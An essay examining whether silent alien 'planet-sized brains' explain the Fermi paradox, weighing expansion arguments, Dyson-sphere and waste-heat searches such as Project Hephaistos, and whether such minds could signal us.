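The number of hard steps measures how difficult it is for dead matter to become a civilisation. A hard step is a necessary development, perhaps the origin of life or of complex cells, that would on average take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are $n$ hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time $T$ is proportional to $T^n$. Planets that complete them all tend to do so at roughly equal intervals, with a similar interval left before they stop being habitable. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years into the Earth's 5.4 billion habitable years, which suggests 12 or 13 steps, and the Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, which suggests four. Hanson and colleagues use six.

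The second parameter, the rate at which loud civilisations appear, is estimated from the date when our own civilisation arose. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation. Some 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, a few by a factor of about 2,000, so most civilisations should arise long after ours. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by supposing that loud civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for new ones. If so, a civilisation like ours can only arise early, and our date indicates roughly when the others appear.

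Hanson and colleagues infer that loud civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, because we see none of them. Light from a slowly expanding civilisation would arrive long before its settlers, and the civilisation would fill a large patch of our sky. If the settlers travel almost as fast as light, few observers have time to see them coming. At the inferred speed, loud civilisations would already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

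Having estimated how many loud civilisations there are, they can ask how many quiet ones there must be for each loud one before we should expect even one quiet neighbour:

| Where and when the quiet civilisation exists | Quiet civilisations needed for each loud one |
|---|---|
| Active anywhere at a time when its light would be reaching us now | over 1,000 |
| In our Galaxy at any time in the past | over 10,000 |
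| Active in our Galaxy now | over 10 million |

The first and last figures assume that a quiet civilisation lasts a million years. Planet-sized brains should last much longer, and if they last indefinitely, the 10 million falls to the 10,000 in the row above. But the planet-sized brain hypothesis is meant to describe a Galaxy with many such minds. A hundred of them would require more than a million quiet civilisations for each loud one, so the chance of a given quiet civilisation turning loud would have to be below one in a million. When one of the paper's authors asked people on Twitter about humanity's prospects, the median answer implied about a 40 per cent chance that we would turn loud.

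These ratios are only as reliable as the explanation of why we are early. If planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life, perhaps because of flares or because one side always faces the star, we may not be early. Hanson and colleagues answer that this assumes life elsewhere must follow a path like the Earth's, and that planets covered in ocean would escape most of these problems. A common way of reasoning from our own existence, which favours theories in which there are more observers like us, would also favour higher ratios. The estimate of how fast loud civilisations spread also assumes that we would see them, because they are defined as visible. If their territory looks only slightly different from empty space, we may have missed it, and the estimate no longer holds.

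Dave Moore's review of the model on Centauri Dreams started an argument about whether expansionist aliens are a projection of human habits. One reader defended the model, saying it makes no claim about typical aliens because it follows only those that expand, however unusual they are. The reader who had raised the objection asked in reply whether there are any "grabby octopi", and suggested that expansion might be vanishingly rare. The defence is fair, but it shifts the disagreement to how unusual expanding civilisations are.

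### The arithmetic of exceptions

That question has a simple mathematical form. If there are $N$ civilisations and each independently stays quiet with probability $q$, the chance that all of them stay quiet is

$$P = q^N$$

| Chance that each stays quiet | 100 civilisations | 1,000 civilisations | 10,000 civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
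| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Silence stops being likely once there are enough civilisations that we should expect about one of them to spread. Armstrong and Sandberg count 2.6 million galaxies from which a civilisation could have reached us. Even if each galaxy had only one civilisation, each would need a 99.99997 per cent chance of staying at home to give us an even chance of having had no visitors.

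The formula fails if something keeps all civilisations quiet at once. Suppose there is a probability $s$ that such a shared cause exists, and that otherwise they decide independently. The chance of silence is then

$$P = s + (1-s)\,q^N$$

With $q$ at 99 per cent and 1,000 civilisations, a shared cause with only a 10 per cent chance of existing raises the probability of silence from 0.004 per cent to just over 10 per cent. With a million civilisations it is still 10 per cent. The result now depends mainly on whether the cause exists, and much less on the number of civilisations or how quiet they would be by choice.

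This lets the planet-sized brain hypothesis meet the non-exclusivity requirement, but only if the cause allows no exceptions. A shared tendency is a much weaker explanation. If the physics of large minds cut each civilisation's chance of spreading from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance that none of 10,000 civilisations would spread would still be only 0.005 per cent.

The known laws of physics apply everywhere, so they are the obvious place to look for something that stops every civilisation from spreading. The speed of light limits how far one mind can extend, and heat limits how fast it can think, but neither prevents it from launching a 30-gram probe. A limit on how long machines can work unattended, or on how fast anyone can safely accelerate them, would prevent spreading. Armstrong and Sandberg mention this possibility but see no theoretical reason for such a limit. If one exists,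 it would keep small civilisations at home as well as large ones, so planet-sized brains would not explain the silence.

Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, considers a different kind of shared cause, in which selection on a cosmic scale tends to eliminate species that make themselves conspicuous, whereas Hanson's selection process favours them. For Kent's process to work, something must find and destroy conspicuous species nearly everywhere without becoming conspicuous itself.

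### City-states and single minds

Defenders of the hypothesis have looked for the shared cause in the nature of large minds, starting from the communication delays that Ćirković and Bradbury point to. A planet-sized brain running at 25 cycles a second would complete nearly 7 billion cycles while it waited for a reply from the nearest star. A part of the brain that far away would have to think for itself, so it would soon become a different mind.

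This explains why a mind would not extend itself across the Galaxy, but not why it would not send a separate machine. The slowness of sailing ships did not stop European states from founding colonies they couldn't control.

Latency could still discourage expansion indirectly. A distant colony that becomes an independent mind may one day become a rival, and a cautious mind might prefer not to create one. But other minds might judge this risk differently. The civilisation Armstrong and Sandberg describe responds to the threat of rivals by spreading to forestall them.

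Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, gives a fuller account of the city-state model, contrasting an Empire-State, which keeps acquiring territory, with a City-State, which uses the resources of its own planetary system ever more efficiently. His main argument, like Rees and Livio's, is that machines would lose the motives that natural selection gave living things, since they have no genes to pass on and no predators or competitors to outbreed. He finds it odd that people who expect machines to replace biology also expect the machines to keep pursuing biological ends.

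He also disputes that old civilisations would need to expand. Fusion in a star turns less than 1 per cent of its mass into usable energy, whereas the gravity of the dead star left behind offers at least ten times as much. A civilisation that could tap that energy would have no pressing reason to leave when its sun burned out. And if it valued an environment it could reshape at will, a simulated world would suit it better than another planet.

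The historical half of the argument is less convincing. Ćirković and Bradbury count at most two dozen empires in history but countless city-states, and they blame the fall of empires partly on a disregard for natural limits. But the number of states is a poor guide to who ends up with the land, which is what matters to Hanson. Many ancient Greek city-states also founded colonies, from Spain to the Black Sea. Ćirković expects his own city-states to watch the Galaxy carefully with "big eyes" and "big ears", including a network of small interstellar probes, much as the Greeks kept scouts abroad. By his own account, such a civilisation would send out machines, so the only answer to Hart's question would be that they are too small for us to notice.

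The defenders' best reply to the arithmetic is that a merged mind has no dissenters. $N$ counts independent decisions, and one civilisation can make many. Suppose each of 100 civilisations has 1,000 groups able to launch a probe, and each group independently has a 99 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that nobody launches is then less than one in $10^{436}$. If each civilisation is a single mind with the same 99 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that nobody launches is 37 per cent.

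The proposal that civilisations merge into superorganisms supports this up to a point. Its author thought that a civilisation of millions of separate minds was less likely to lose itself in computer games than one whose minds had merged. But he also gave reasons to expect merging. Technology makes people more dependent on one another (few Californians could now survive as subsistence farmers), and the most integrated societies might outcompete the rest.

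But that proposal explains the silence mainly by extinction. A disease, a bad bet on next year's harvest or a suicide could end a species with one member in one habitat. A reader of the blog post objected that a well-coordinated organism could plan for such risks. The author replied that it would have had no chance to learn from experience, since its first serious mistake would kill it. This vulnerability is a problem for the planet-sized brain hypothesis, which requires such minds to survive in silence for billions of years. It also gives a single mind that understands its position a strong reason to put a copy of itself somewhere else.

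Merging into a single mind has two other weaknesses as a shared cause of civilisations staying quiet. First, practically every civilisation must merge before any faction leaves, so the explanation still requires uniform behaviour, in merging early rather than in staying quiet. Second, a single mind can change its policy. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance of deciding to expand in each million years, it has only a 37 per cent chance of staying at home for a billion years. The chance that 100 such minds all stay at home that long is practically zero.

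### Expansion that stalls

Other writers accept that some civilisations set out and ask whether they would get far. Sagan and Newman argued in 1981 that long-lived civilisations must have slow population growth, so settlers might need as long as the age of the Galaxy to fill it. They assumed that only crowded planets send out ships. Jason Wright and colleagues later objected that migration between stars could hardly relieve overcrowding, and that crowding doesn't explain most human migrations. They also gave the name "monocultural fallacy" to the assumption that all of a species' settlements would permanently share one attitude.

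*The Sustainability Solution* extends Sagan and Newman's point beyond population. Haqq-Misra and Baum observe that exponential growth in human societies is often, perhaps always, unsustainable, and that some societies, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, have not grown exponentially at all. If the same is true elsewhere, fast-growing civilisations either slow down or collapse. One that collapsed might leave ruins across the Galaxy, becoming what they call a graveyard civilisation.

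Exponential growth in resource use has to end, because a civilisation can't travel faster than light to fetch more. At 3 per cent a year, its needs would grow by a factor of about 7 trillion in 1,000 years, while ships at a tenth of light speed could have reached only the nearest 10,000 or so stars. But a settlement frontier can advance at a steady speed without exponential growth, and one 1,000 times slower than Hart's would still cross the Galaxy in 650 million years. The sustainability argument therefore works only if growth nearly stops or ends in collapse. Haqq-Misra and Baum also accept that slow-growing civilisations could explore with small, long-lived probes, and they recommend searching the Solar System for these probes.

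Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues showed how settlement could stall without assuming anything about motives. In their model, a settled system launches probes with limited range and speed, and each probe settles the unoccupied system it can reach soonest. Only some systems are suitable, which they call the Aurora effect, after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about a world that looks habitable but proves impossible to settle. The stars also move, bringing new targets into range over time.

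When suitable systems are sparse, a settlement usually has to wait for one to drift past. The average wait is

$$T_c = \frac{1}{f\rho\, v_s\, \pi d_p^2}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of systems that are suitable, $\rho$ the density of stars, $v_s$ their typical speed and $d_p$ the range of a probe. The nearby Galaxy has about 0.0023 stars per cubic light-year, moving at roughly 30 km a second. If one system in ten is suitable and probes can travel 10 light-years, the wait is about 140,000 years. Settlements that typically last less than that would tend to die out before they could found a successor.

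When civilisations die about as often as new ones replace them, the Galaxy reaches a steady state in which some suitable systems are occupied and others are empty. Chance clusters of good worlds can stay inhabited for a long time in the middle of large empty regions. The Earth might lie in one of those regions, or settlers might have come here so long ago that geology has erased the evidence. In either case, Fact A would no longer show that we are alone. But in the same model, when civilisations don't die out, settlers can readily fill the Galaxy, even at modest speeds.

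This is a better answer to Hart than any appeal to alien preferences, but it fits badly with planet-sized brains. The steady state depends on civilisations dying, but the brains are supposed to endure. Settlers in the model have few worlds to choose from because most are unsuitable, which matters much less to a machine that can live on an asteroid. If every system is suitable, a probe with a range of 10 light-years has about ten stars within reach at any time and hardly needs to wait.

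### Computing at home and sending probes anyway

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev argues that a civilisation can compute at home and still send backups to other stars. His argument depends on the backups requiring few resources.

Ivliev imagines 10 kg probes travelling at 1 per cent of light speed, each with a kinetic energy of about $4.5 \times 10^{13}$ joules. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach every star within about 100 light-years, and all the probes together would carry as much energy as humanity used in about six hours in 2021. Even Zeus, Sandberg's cold planet-sized brain, could supply this energy. At 4 K it sheds only 10 billion watts, but each year's probe would need only as much energy as it sheds in 75 minutes. If each successful probe then built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion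 of them within a few million years.

He puts the choice as an inequality. Let $V$ be the value a civilisation places on its long-term survival, $p$ the chance in a billion years that a local disaster destroys it, and $c$ the cost of the backups as a share of its energy budget. Backups are worthwhile if

$$pV > c$$

For Zeus, $c$ would be about 0.014 per cent. If it valued its survival as much as its whole energy budget, even a one-in-7,000 chance of disaster would justify using that energy. A mind could reasonably refuse only if it faced no risk or cared nothing about the long term. Ivliev doubts that a mind could be free of risk, and thinks indifference to the long term is unusual and would not be shared by every civilisation.

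The inequality leaves out some possible drawbacks. A probe that carries an archive doesn't preserve the mind that sent it, and a probe able to rebuild that mind might create a rival too far away to supervise. Ivliev proposes limiting how often probes can copy themselves and letting their makers shut them down. But an order to a probe 100 light-years away takes a century to arrive, so the limits would have to be built in from the start and preserved in every later copy. A civilisation worried about this could send archives that don't copy themselves. These would be safer and take fewer resources, but would be less useful as a backup.

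Ivliev concludes that no old, stable civilisation with this ability arose close enough to reach us, because at least one would have sent probes. But he also expects the probes to be small, inactive for long periods and hard to notice. This weakens his conclusion, because the harder the probes are to notice, the less evidence their apparent absence provides. Armstrong and Sandberg make a similar concession about expansion between galaxies, writing that "discreetly grabbing the cosmos would only be slightly harder than blatantly doing so." A planet-sized brain with a few dormant probes in our asteroid belt would be consistent with both Ivliev's argument for expansion and everything astronomers have observed so far.

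## Would a giant mind show up in telescopes?

Dormant probes may be too small to notice. A planet-sized computer is much larger, but its power consumption matters more to astronomers than its size, because it must release all the energy it uses as heat.

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson turned this into a way of looking for other civilisations. He thought highly developed ones would probably convert starlight into infrared radiation on a large scale as they used energy, and he proposed looking for it alongside the radio searches that had just begun. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), the idea grew out of his suspicion that an intelligent civilisation might have no interest in communicating. Dyson first wrote of a spherical shell, but Vidal and colleagues recount that he told early critics he meant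 a swarm of orbiting collectors, since a solid sphere would be very unstable.

*Slysh haloes* considers whether a civilisation could avoid giving off waste heat by storing the energy or beaming it away. A planet of the Earth's mass that stored the Sun's whole output would, within about a week, hold enough energy to tear itself apart. A beam carries away energy but very little disorder, so it can't remove the heat that erasing information produces.

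### How bright is a planet-sized brain?

The brightest case is the sphere in Sandberg's cooling calculation, which has a radius of 6,000 km and a surface at 3,600 K, just short of melting. With the figures from *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, its total output is

$$L = 4\pi R^2\sigma T^4 \approx 4\times10^{21}\ \text{W}$$

That is about one part in 90,000 of the Sun's output, and a solid body of that size can't radiate more from its surface. At 1,000 K it would radiate 1/168 as much, and at 4 K, the temperature of Sandberg's Zeus, almost nothing by comparison.

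A 6,000 km brain that ran on sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have much less power. Sunlight there delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre of surface facing it, so the planet would catch 1.5 × 10¹⁷ watts, less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. It would give off no more heat than a dark natural planet in the same orbit, whereas a Dyson sphere captures nearly all of its star's light.

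An old search used spectra from IRAS, a satellite that mapped the infrared sky in 1983, and could have detected a Dyson sphere as luminous as the Sun from about 980 light-years away. Around a million Sun-like stars lie within that distance. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so the range of such a search is proportional to the square root of the object's power.

| Object | Power | Share of the Sun's output | Reach of the IRAS search |
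|---|---|---|---|
| Planet-sized brain on sunlight | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ W | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 light-days |
| Planet-sized brain at 3,600 K | 4 × 10²¹ W | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 light-years |
| Dyson sphere around the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | nearly 1 | 980 light-years |

The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, so the search would have missed both kinds of brain around any star except the Sun. The figure for the hot brain is also an overestimate, because an object at 3,600 K emits mostly at much shorter wavelengths than the search covered.

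Better telescopes might see such a brain without anyone recognising it. A solitary one at 3,600 K would have roughly the size, colour and brightness of a very old white dwarf, the burnt-out core of a dead star. One orbiting a Sun-like star would block about 0.007 per cent of the star's light each time it passed in front, and astronomers would probably record it as a small planet.

The brain stays hidden only if its makers stop at one planet or a few. If their power use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would rise from that of one hot brain to the Sun's entire output in less than 400 years. Starting from a planet run on the sunlight it receives, the same growth would take about 730 years. Signal delay doesn't limit how many minds a civilisation builds, so the hypothesis needs some other reason for growth to stop.

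### Searching nearby stars

Early infrared searches failed because natural infrared sources were so abundant. IRAS found sources all over the sky, but they seemed to be young stars still wrapped in the dust from which they had formed. BBVA OpenMind quotes Dyson reaching the same conclusion.

*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), the best-known recent search, looked for Dyson spheres among about 5 million stars within 980 light-years. It compared measurements from Gaia in visible light, 2MASS in the near infrared and the space telescope WISE in the mid-infrared with models of stars partly surrounded by Dyson spheres. Seven candidates remained after the search discarded stars that showed obvious signs of youth or had other natural explanations. All were M dwarfs, the small, cool stars that make up about three quarters of nearby stars. Each seemed to give off too much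 light at wavelengths of 12 and 22 micrometres. The models could explain the excess with structures at 100 to 275 K that captured 7 to 17 per cent of the star's light.

Other astronomers soon suggested that the extra light came from distant galaxies behind the stars. WISE blurs each source over about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a galaxy close to the line of sight would blend with the star. The main candidates were hot dust-obscured galaxies, in which dust around a giant black hole hides most of the visible light and glows brightly in the infrared.

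Candidate G was the first to be discounted. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025, *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G*) used networks of radio telescopes to show that a radio source near the star in the sky was the active core of a background galaxy, more than 5 arcseconds from the star. They detected no radio emission from the star itself.

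In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) studied the seven candidates and three similar stars, labelled H, I and J, whose WISE signals had been too weak for the original list. All ten had the masses, sizes and surface gravities of normal adult M dwarfs. Four of the five with spectra lacked the hydrogen emission that gas falling onto a young star produces, and the fifth showed only the weak emission of an ordinary active star. The infrared light was therefore unlikely to come from dusty discs left over from the stars' births, but its source remained unexplained.

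In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) reported James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) observations of the Dyson sphere candidates D and E. They found a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star, billions of light-years behind it. At 15 micrometres, the star contributes only about 2 per cent of the combined light for D and 10 per cent for E. A Dyson sphere matching the original models would have been less than 0.01 arcseconds across, so JWST would have seen it and its star as a single point. The galaxy behind D may be a hot dust-obscured one, while the galaxy behind E is probably forming stars rapidly.

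Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the remaining stars against older observations. They looked for radio sources, for faint neighbours in deep images, and for shifts between the star's position in visible light and the centre of the infrared glow. Together with the other studies, their work leaves the original seven as follows:

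| Candidate | Distance in light-years | Starlight a Dyson sphere would have to capture | Evidence by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 | 8% | A radio source almost exactly in line with the star, probably a galaxy |
| B | 690 | 7% | Strong evidence of a galaxy about 3 arcseconds away |
| C | 720 | 14% | Strong evidence of a galaxy 3.5 arcseconds away |
| D | 690 | 16% | JWST shows a background galaxy |
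| E | 900 | 8% | JWST shows a background galaxy |
| F | 860 | 17% | No galaxy found so far |
| G | 820 | 13% | Radio images show a background galaxy |

Candidate F is not very mysterious. Ren and colleagues had classed D, E and F together as stars with only weak evidence of contamination, and JWST then found a galaxy beside both D and E. The lack of a radio source near F does little to rule out a galaxy there, because Ren and colleagues found radio detections for only 12 of 144 known hot dust-obscured galaxies.

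Suazo and colleagues thought background galaxies could explain only a minor fraction of the candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues, who include several members of the original team, explain the error. The original team estimated that about 12 stars in a million would have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both long wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But a star might be in that group only because a galaxy behind it made it seem bright enough to detect. Applying the rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60, though this is too high because other checks would have removed many of them.

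It is still uncertain whether there are enough hot dust-obscured galaxies to explain all seven candidates. If the galaxies can lie up to 3.25 arcseconds from the stars, there must be at least one for every two square degrees of sky, about 16 times as many as one survey counted. Most of the candidates are fainter than the galaxies in that survey, and Zackrisson and colleagues think there could be ten times as many at the candidates' brightness, which would be nearly enough. It would fall well short if the typical separation were only 1 arcsecond, as with D and E, but other kinds of galaxy can also contribute, and the one near E may well be an example.

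The project has found no confirmed Dyson sphere, but it searched only stars visible to Gaia, so it would have missed any that were completely enclosed. Planet-sized brains would also have been far too faint for it to detect. For an M dwarf with 3 per cent of the Sun's output, roughly the upper limit for D and E, an infrared excess of 7 per cent equals the power of about 190 brains at 3,600 K.

### Searching whole galaxies

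If civilisations build swarms around one star after another, their combined waste heat should eventually change how a whole galaxy looks. Wright and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I*, proposed looking for this with WISE, which was 1,000 times more sensitive than IRAS and produced images five times sharper. That was enough to study about 100,000 galaxies.

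Griffith and colleagues (2015), in part III of the same series, carried out the search by looking for galaxies with unusually strong mid-infrared light. They found some puzzling ones, including red spirals that form few stars. But the survey relied on colours in WISE's broad filters, through which dusty galaxies and feeding black holes can look much like a galaxy full of Dyson spheres. It could therefore set limits only on civilisations that used more than about 50 to 80 per cent of their galaxy's starlight.

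A newer method is about ten times as sensitive. It uses the fact that a swarm must take light from one part of the spectrum before it can add heat to another. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) modelled the stars, gas, dust and central black hole of each of 129 nearby galaxies, using its brightness in 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. They then tested whether adding Dyson spheres improved the fit enough to justify a more complicated model. In 1,419 trials with artificial swarms added to the data, they could detect a swarm using 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in a quiet galaxy, but in a dusty spiral that was still forming stars, the swarm had to use about 20 per cent.

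The light from all 129 galaxies can be explained without Dyson spheres. In a typical quiet galaxy without a dominant central black hole, the data limit a warm swarm to less than 0.3 per cent of the starlight, although a swarm would have to use more than that to be detected convincingly. The sample is small, but it implies with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies host swarms that use a quarter of their light.

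Also in 2026, Huang and colleagues used WISE data on about 20,000 galaxies to set an upper limit of 1.7 to 2.9 per cent on the share of starlight captured by swarms. They made the cautious assumption that all the mid-infrared light could be technological. Curtis and colleagues point out, however, that Huang's team excluded the galaxies where a swarm would be hardest to tell from nature, and compared every galaxy with the Milky Way's starlight. The limit is therefore an average for the galaxies that remained in the sample.

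These surveys can find a civilisation that has spread through much of its galaxy, but not one that has stayed around its own star. Matching 4 per cent of the light from 10 billion Suns would take about 36 trillion planet-sized brains at 3,600 K. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy next to ours, using their method on the Sun's neighbourhood. One patch of the image would contain about a thousand stars with a combined output of some 500 Suns. Even a complete Dyson sphere around the Sun would fall short of the detection threshold by a factor of ten or more. The astronomer could be confident of a detection only if we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 15 to 30 light-years.

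The surveys are also unlikely to catch a civilisation while it is spreading. Settlers would cross a galaxy quickly compared with its age, so at any moment nearly every galaxy should be either untouched or fully settled, unless the expansion stalls.

### What the cold would hide

Most searches for Dyson spheres have looked for structures at about 100 to 600 K. They would miss a civilisation that moved its computers somewhere colder, where erasing a bit takes less energy. *Slysh haloes* argues that some telescopes would still detect it, because it must radiate its waste heat. Radiating one watt takes about 0.001 square metres of two-sided radiator at 300 K, 11 square metres at 30 K and 425 square metres at 12 K.

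Suppose a civilisation used as much power as the 3,600 K brain but released the heat at 12 K. Its radiators would have the area of a disc almost as wide as Jupiter's orbit. If they were thin sheets weighing 5 grams per square metre, they would have about ten times the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. A sheet orbiting a star like the Sun would naturally settle near 12 K at roughly 540 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, so the radiators would form a vast, sparse cloud, which the paper calls a Slysh halo.

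The halo would block only about one part in 90,000 of the star's light. No ordinary measurement of the star would reveal it, but telescopes working at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and radio, could. Existing ones can detect about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts from a halo 33 light-years away, so they could detect this one from about 250 light-years. Spreading the brain's heat over even colder radiators would make it easier to find, because at the same power a halo at 10 K is 14 times brighter than one at 30 K at a standard observing frequency.

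Being cold hides a planet-sized brain only if it uses little energy. The same telescopes could detect a sunlight-powered brain's waste heat only within about 1.5 light-years, and they could not detect Zeus.

Nobody has yet done a full search for such haloes. Astronomers have surveyed nearby stars for cold dust, and *Slysh haloes* proposes reusing those data to look for waste heat down to around 10²⁰ watts. Natural dust complicates the search, but its spectrum should differ from a halo's because dust grains radiate less efficiently at longer wavelengths, whereas a large solid sheet should radiate about equally well at all of them. A civilisation could in principle avoid detection by building radiators that emit little at the frequencies astronomers use.

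In 2016 Brian Lacki searched for an extreme version of cold computing, a galaxy entirely enclosed by screens just above the temperature of the cosmic microwave background. According to Curtis and colleagues, he found no match in a Planck satellite catalogue, a result that covers about 3 million galaxies. He concluded that civilisations using the output of a whole galaxy effectively don't exist in the observable universe. But his data rule out only complete enclosure at very low temperatures. Lacki later showed that a civilisation might enclose only the faint stars, which live longest, and leave the bright ones, which produce most of a galaxy's light, uncovered.

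A large swarm would be detectable at any temperature because it blocks starlight. One that captured half of a star's light would halve the star's brightness, averaged over all directions. Zackrisson and colleagues also expect the star to flicker as the larger pieces cross in front of it. A civilisation that used much less power would avoid this dimming. *Stellar J-Harvesting* (2026) considers drawing energy from a star's rotation. Extracting half of that energy over a billion years would provide about 10¹⁸ watts. From 3,000 light-years away, the waste heat would be far too faint for WISE to detect, and the only sign would be in how the star spins.

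A mind on the scale of a star would be harder to hide. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on how to look for such minds around black holes, concludes that these minds must re-radiate nearly all the energy they absorb. A compact design with short signal delays would glow from a smaller, hotter area, while a more extended one would be brighter in the mid-infrared. The report allows that such a mind might disguise itself as a natural object, but this would explain the silence only if such minds shared a motive to hide.

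### Looking for artefacts instead of messages

Bradbury, Ćirković and Dvorsky (2011), in *Dysonian Approach to SETI*, criticised SETI's long-standing focus on deliberate radio signals. They wanted the field to learn from its opponents' arguments, especially the Fermi paradox, and to draw more on astrobiology and studies of our own future. They proposed a complementary programme, named after Dyson, to look for the works of advanced civilisations. Centauri Dreams' *Rethinking SETI's Targets* (2012) stresses that this programme would not replace existing searches.

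The main advantage of searching for waste heat is that it doesn't depend on anyone wanting to talk. Centauri Dreams' *Eternal Monuments Among the Stars* (2012) contrasts this with the early SETI pioneers, many of whom took a need to communicate for granted. If old minds have no interest in us, listening for their messages will fail, but their waste heat will still reach us. Astronomers also don't have to guess a frequency or a code, or look during the short period when a civilisation leaks radio signals. One infrared survey can cover millions of stars.

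The weakness of searching for waste heat is that many natural sources look similar. Korn and colleagues note that waste heat does well on six of the nine criteria that the astronomer Sofia Sheikh proposed for judging technosignatures, but remains ambiguous. Explaining just three of Project Hephaistos's seven candidates took two years and some of the world's best telescopes. Curtis and colleagues suggest starting with a less demanding test. Dust that produces infrared light also reddens the light of a galaxy's glowing gas, whereas a swarm around the stars need not. A strong infrared excess with little reddening would therefore be hard to explain by dust.

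Ćirković and Bradbury, who helped write the proposal, had already argued that advanced civilisations would be hard to see from afar. If they were right, infrared surveys of stars and galaxies are best at finding the civilisations they considered least likely. The search would still be worthwhile, because it can rule out growth on a stellar or galactic scale, and a civilisation that behaved differently from the rest might be the easiest to find.

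Some of the limits come from the instruments. PRIMA, a proposed far-infrared space telescope, could measure swarms colder than about 150 K, which WISE and its contemporaries could not. GREX-PLUS, another proposed telescope, would resolve 1 to 2 arcseconds at wavelengths of 5 to 8 micrometres, several times sharper than WISE. Both would help to separate Dyson spheres from galaxies and dust, but a planet-sized brain powered by its star's light would still look much like a dark planet.

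## Would such minds ignore us or be beyond our understanding?

Today's telescopes could not tell a planet-sized brain that ran on starlight from a dark planet, so the plainest sign of one would be a message. Defenders of the hypothesis give four different reasons why none has come:

- Such minds think far too fast or too slowly for us.
- Their messages look like noise.
- Their ideas are beyond our understanding.
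- They could talk to us but don't care to.

Popular accounts tend to reduce all of these possibilities to the remark that we are ants to such minds. The distinctions matter because a vast mind that wanted to reach us could probably overcome a difference in speed, code or ideas.

### Thinking at another speed

In Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985), the astronomer Ellie Arroway spends years listening for alien messages and hearing none. At one point she wonders whether a message might be coming in very slowly or very quickly, according to Black Gate's chapter-by-chapter summary, *The Dream of the Numinous* (2021). Writers on the Fermi paradox have extended this idea, suggesting that aliens might think many orders of magnitude slower or faster than we do, and that we would mistake their broadcasts for background noise.

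Nobody has any evidence about how fast aliens think. Physics permits a planet-sized brain to think at almost any pace from about ours down to one thought every few years, and its smallest parts could run far faster than neurons. So it is reasonable to suppose that such a mind might think at a different speed from ours, but it doesn't follow that we would miss its signal.

If a sender were so slow that it changed its signal only once a year, we would find the transmitter without noticing that it carried a message. Radio astronomers would pick up an almost pure tone, which natural sources don't make. The atoms in a gas cloud are always moving, and their motion broadens any line they emit. At 1.4 GHz, an atom moving at only 100 metres a second shifts the line by nearly 500 hertz. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) concludes that any line too narrow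 for a moving gas to produce must come from technology.

A very fast sender would stand out if it used short pulses. No object can change its brightness faster than light can cross it, so a flash lasting a billionth of a second comes from something no wider than about 30 centimetres. Hardly anything natural of that size is bright enough to see from another star. A dense, continuous stream would instead spread over a wide band and might well look like noise, but that would be because of how it was coded.

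A mind that thinks much faster than ours might also avoid talking to us because it would be too slow. If it thought a million times faster than a person, a ten-second sentence would seem to last nearly four months, and a question sent 10 light-years would take the equivalent of 20 million years to be answered. It could still record our signals and study them at its own pace, much as biologists use time-lapse film to watch plants grow.

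A layered mind of the kind Sandberg described in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* could think much faster than we do and still keep pace with the outside world through its slower levels. If its planet-wide thoughts instead took years, a small region could still hold a conversation in seconds. A difference in speed would therefore keep a layered mind silent only if it didn't care to use the layer that matches our pace.

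### Messages that look like heat

The claim about noise has the firmest basis, because physicists have proved a version of it. Lachmann, Newman and Moore, in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, a paper that circulated in 1999 and appeared in a journal in 2004, started from the work of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s. Shannon measured the information in a message by how many others the sender might have chosen:

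$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the sender chooses message $i$. The total is largest when every message is equally likely. In a stream of such messages, no letter is more common than the others and no patterns recur, so it looks random to anyone who lacks the code.

Lachmann and colleagues applied this to light and radio to find the most information a sender could transmit with a fixed amount of energy. They imagined a long tube with perfectly reflecting walls and radiation inside, in which each possible arrangement of the radiation stands for one message. Shannon's formula is also the formula for entropy in physics, so the sender conveys the most information by using each arrangement with the probability it would have in thermal equilibrium. The radiation then has the spectrum of a black body, an ideal thermal glow. If one end of the tube opens, the radiation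 escapes as the transmission. No other transmission from the same volume could carry more information for the same energy. If one did, running it backwards in time would trap it in the tube and give the tube more entropy than the maximum.

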